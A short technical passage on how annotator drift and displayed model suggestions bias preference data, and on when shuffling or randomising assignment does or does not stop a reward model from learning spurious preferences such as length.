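Drift is harmless in this sense only when it makes people less attentive. Suppose an annotator's choices reflect the full difference between two responses for half a session and only a quarter of it for the other half. A true difference of 1 then produces a fitted difference of 0.60, but the better response still scores higher if the pairs are in random order. Shuffling doesn't remove drift towards a particular kind of response. If tired annotators start to prefer short answers, shuffling spreads that preference evenly over the dataset, and the reward model learns it.

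The effect of anchors depends on how the project assigns them. Suggesting each response to a random half of the annotators would have the same effect as randomizing position. But swapping the responses' positions does not cancel the bias from a model's suggestions. If the displayed scores favour long responses, the reward model can learn a preference for length as if it were the annotators' own.
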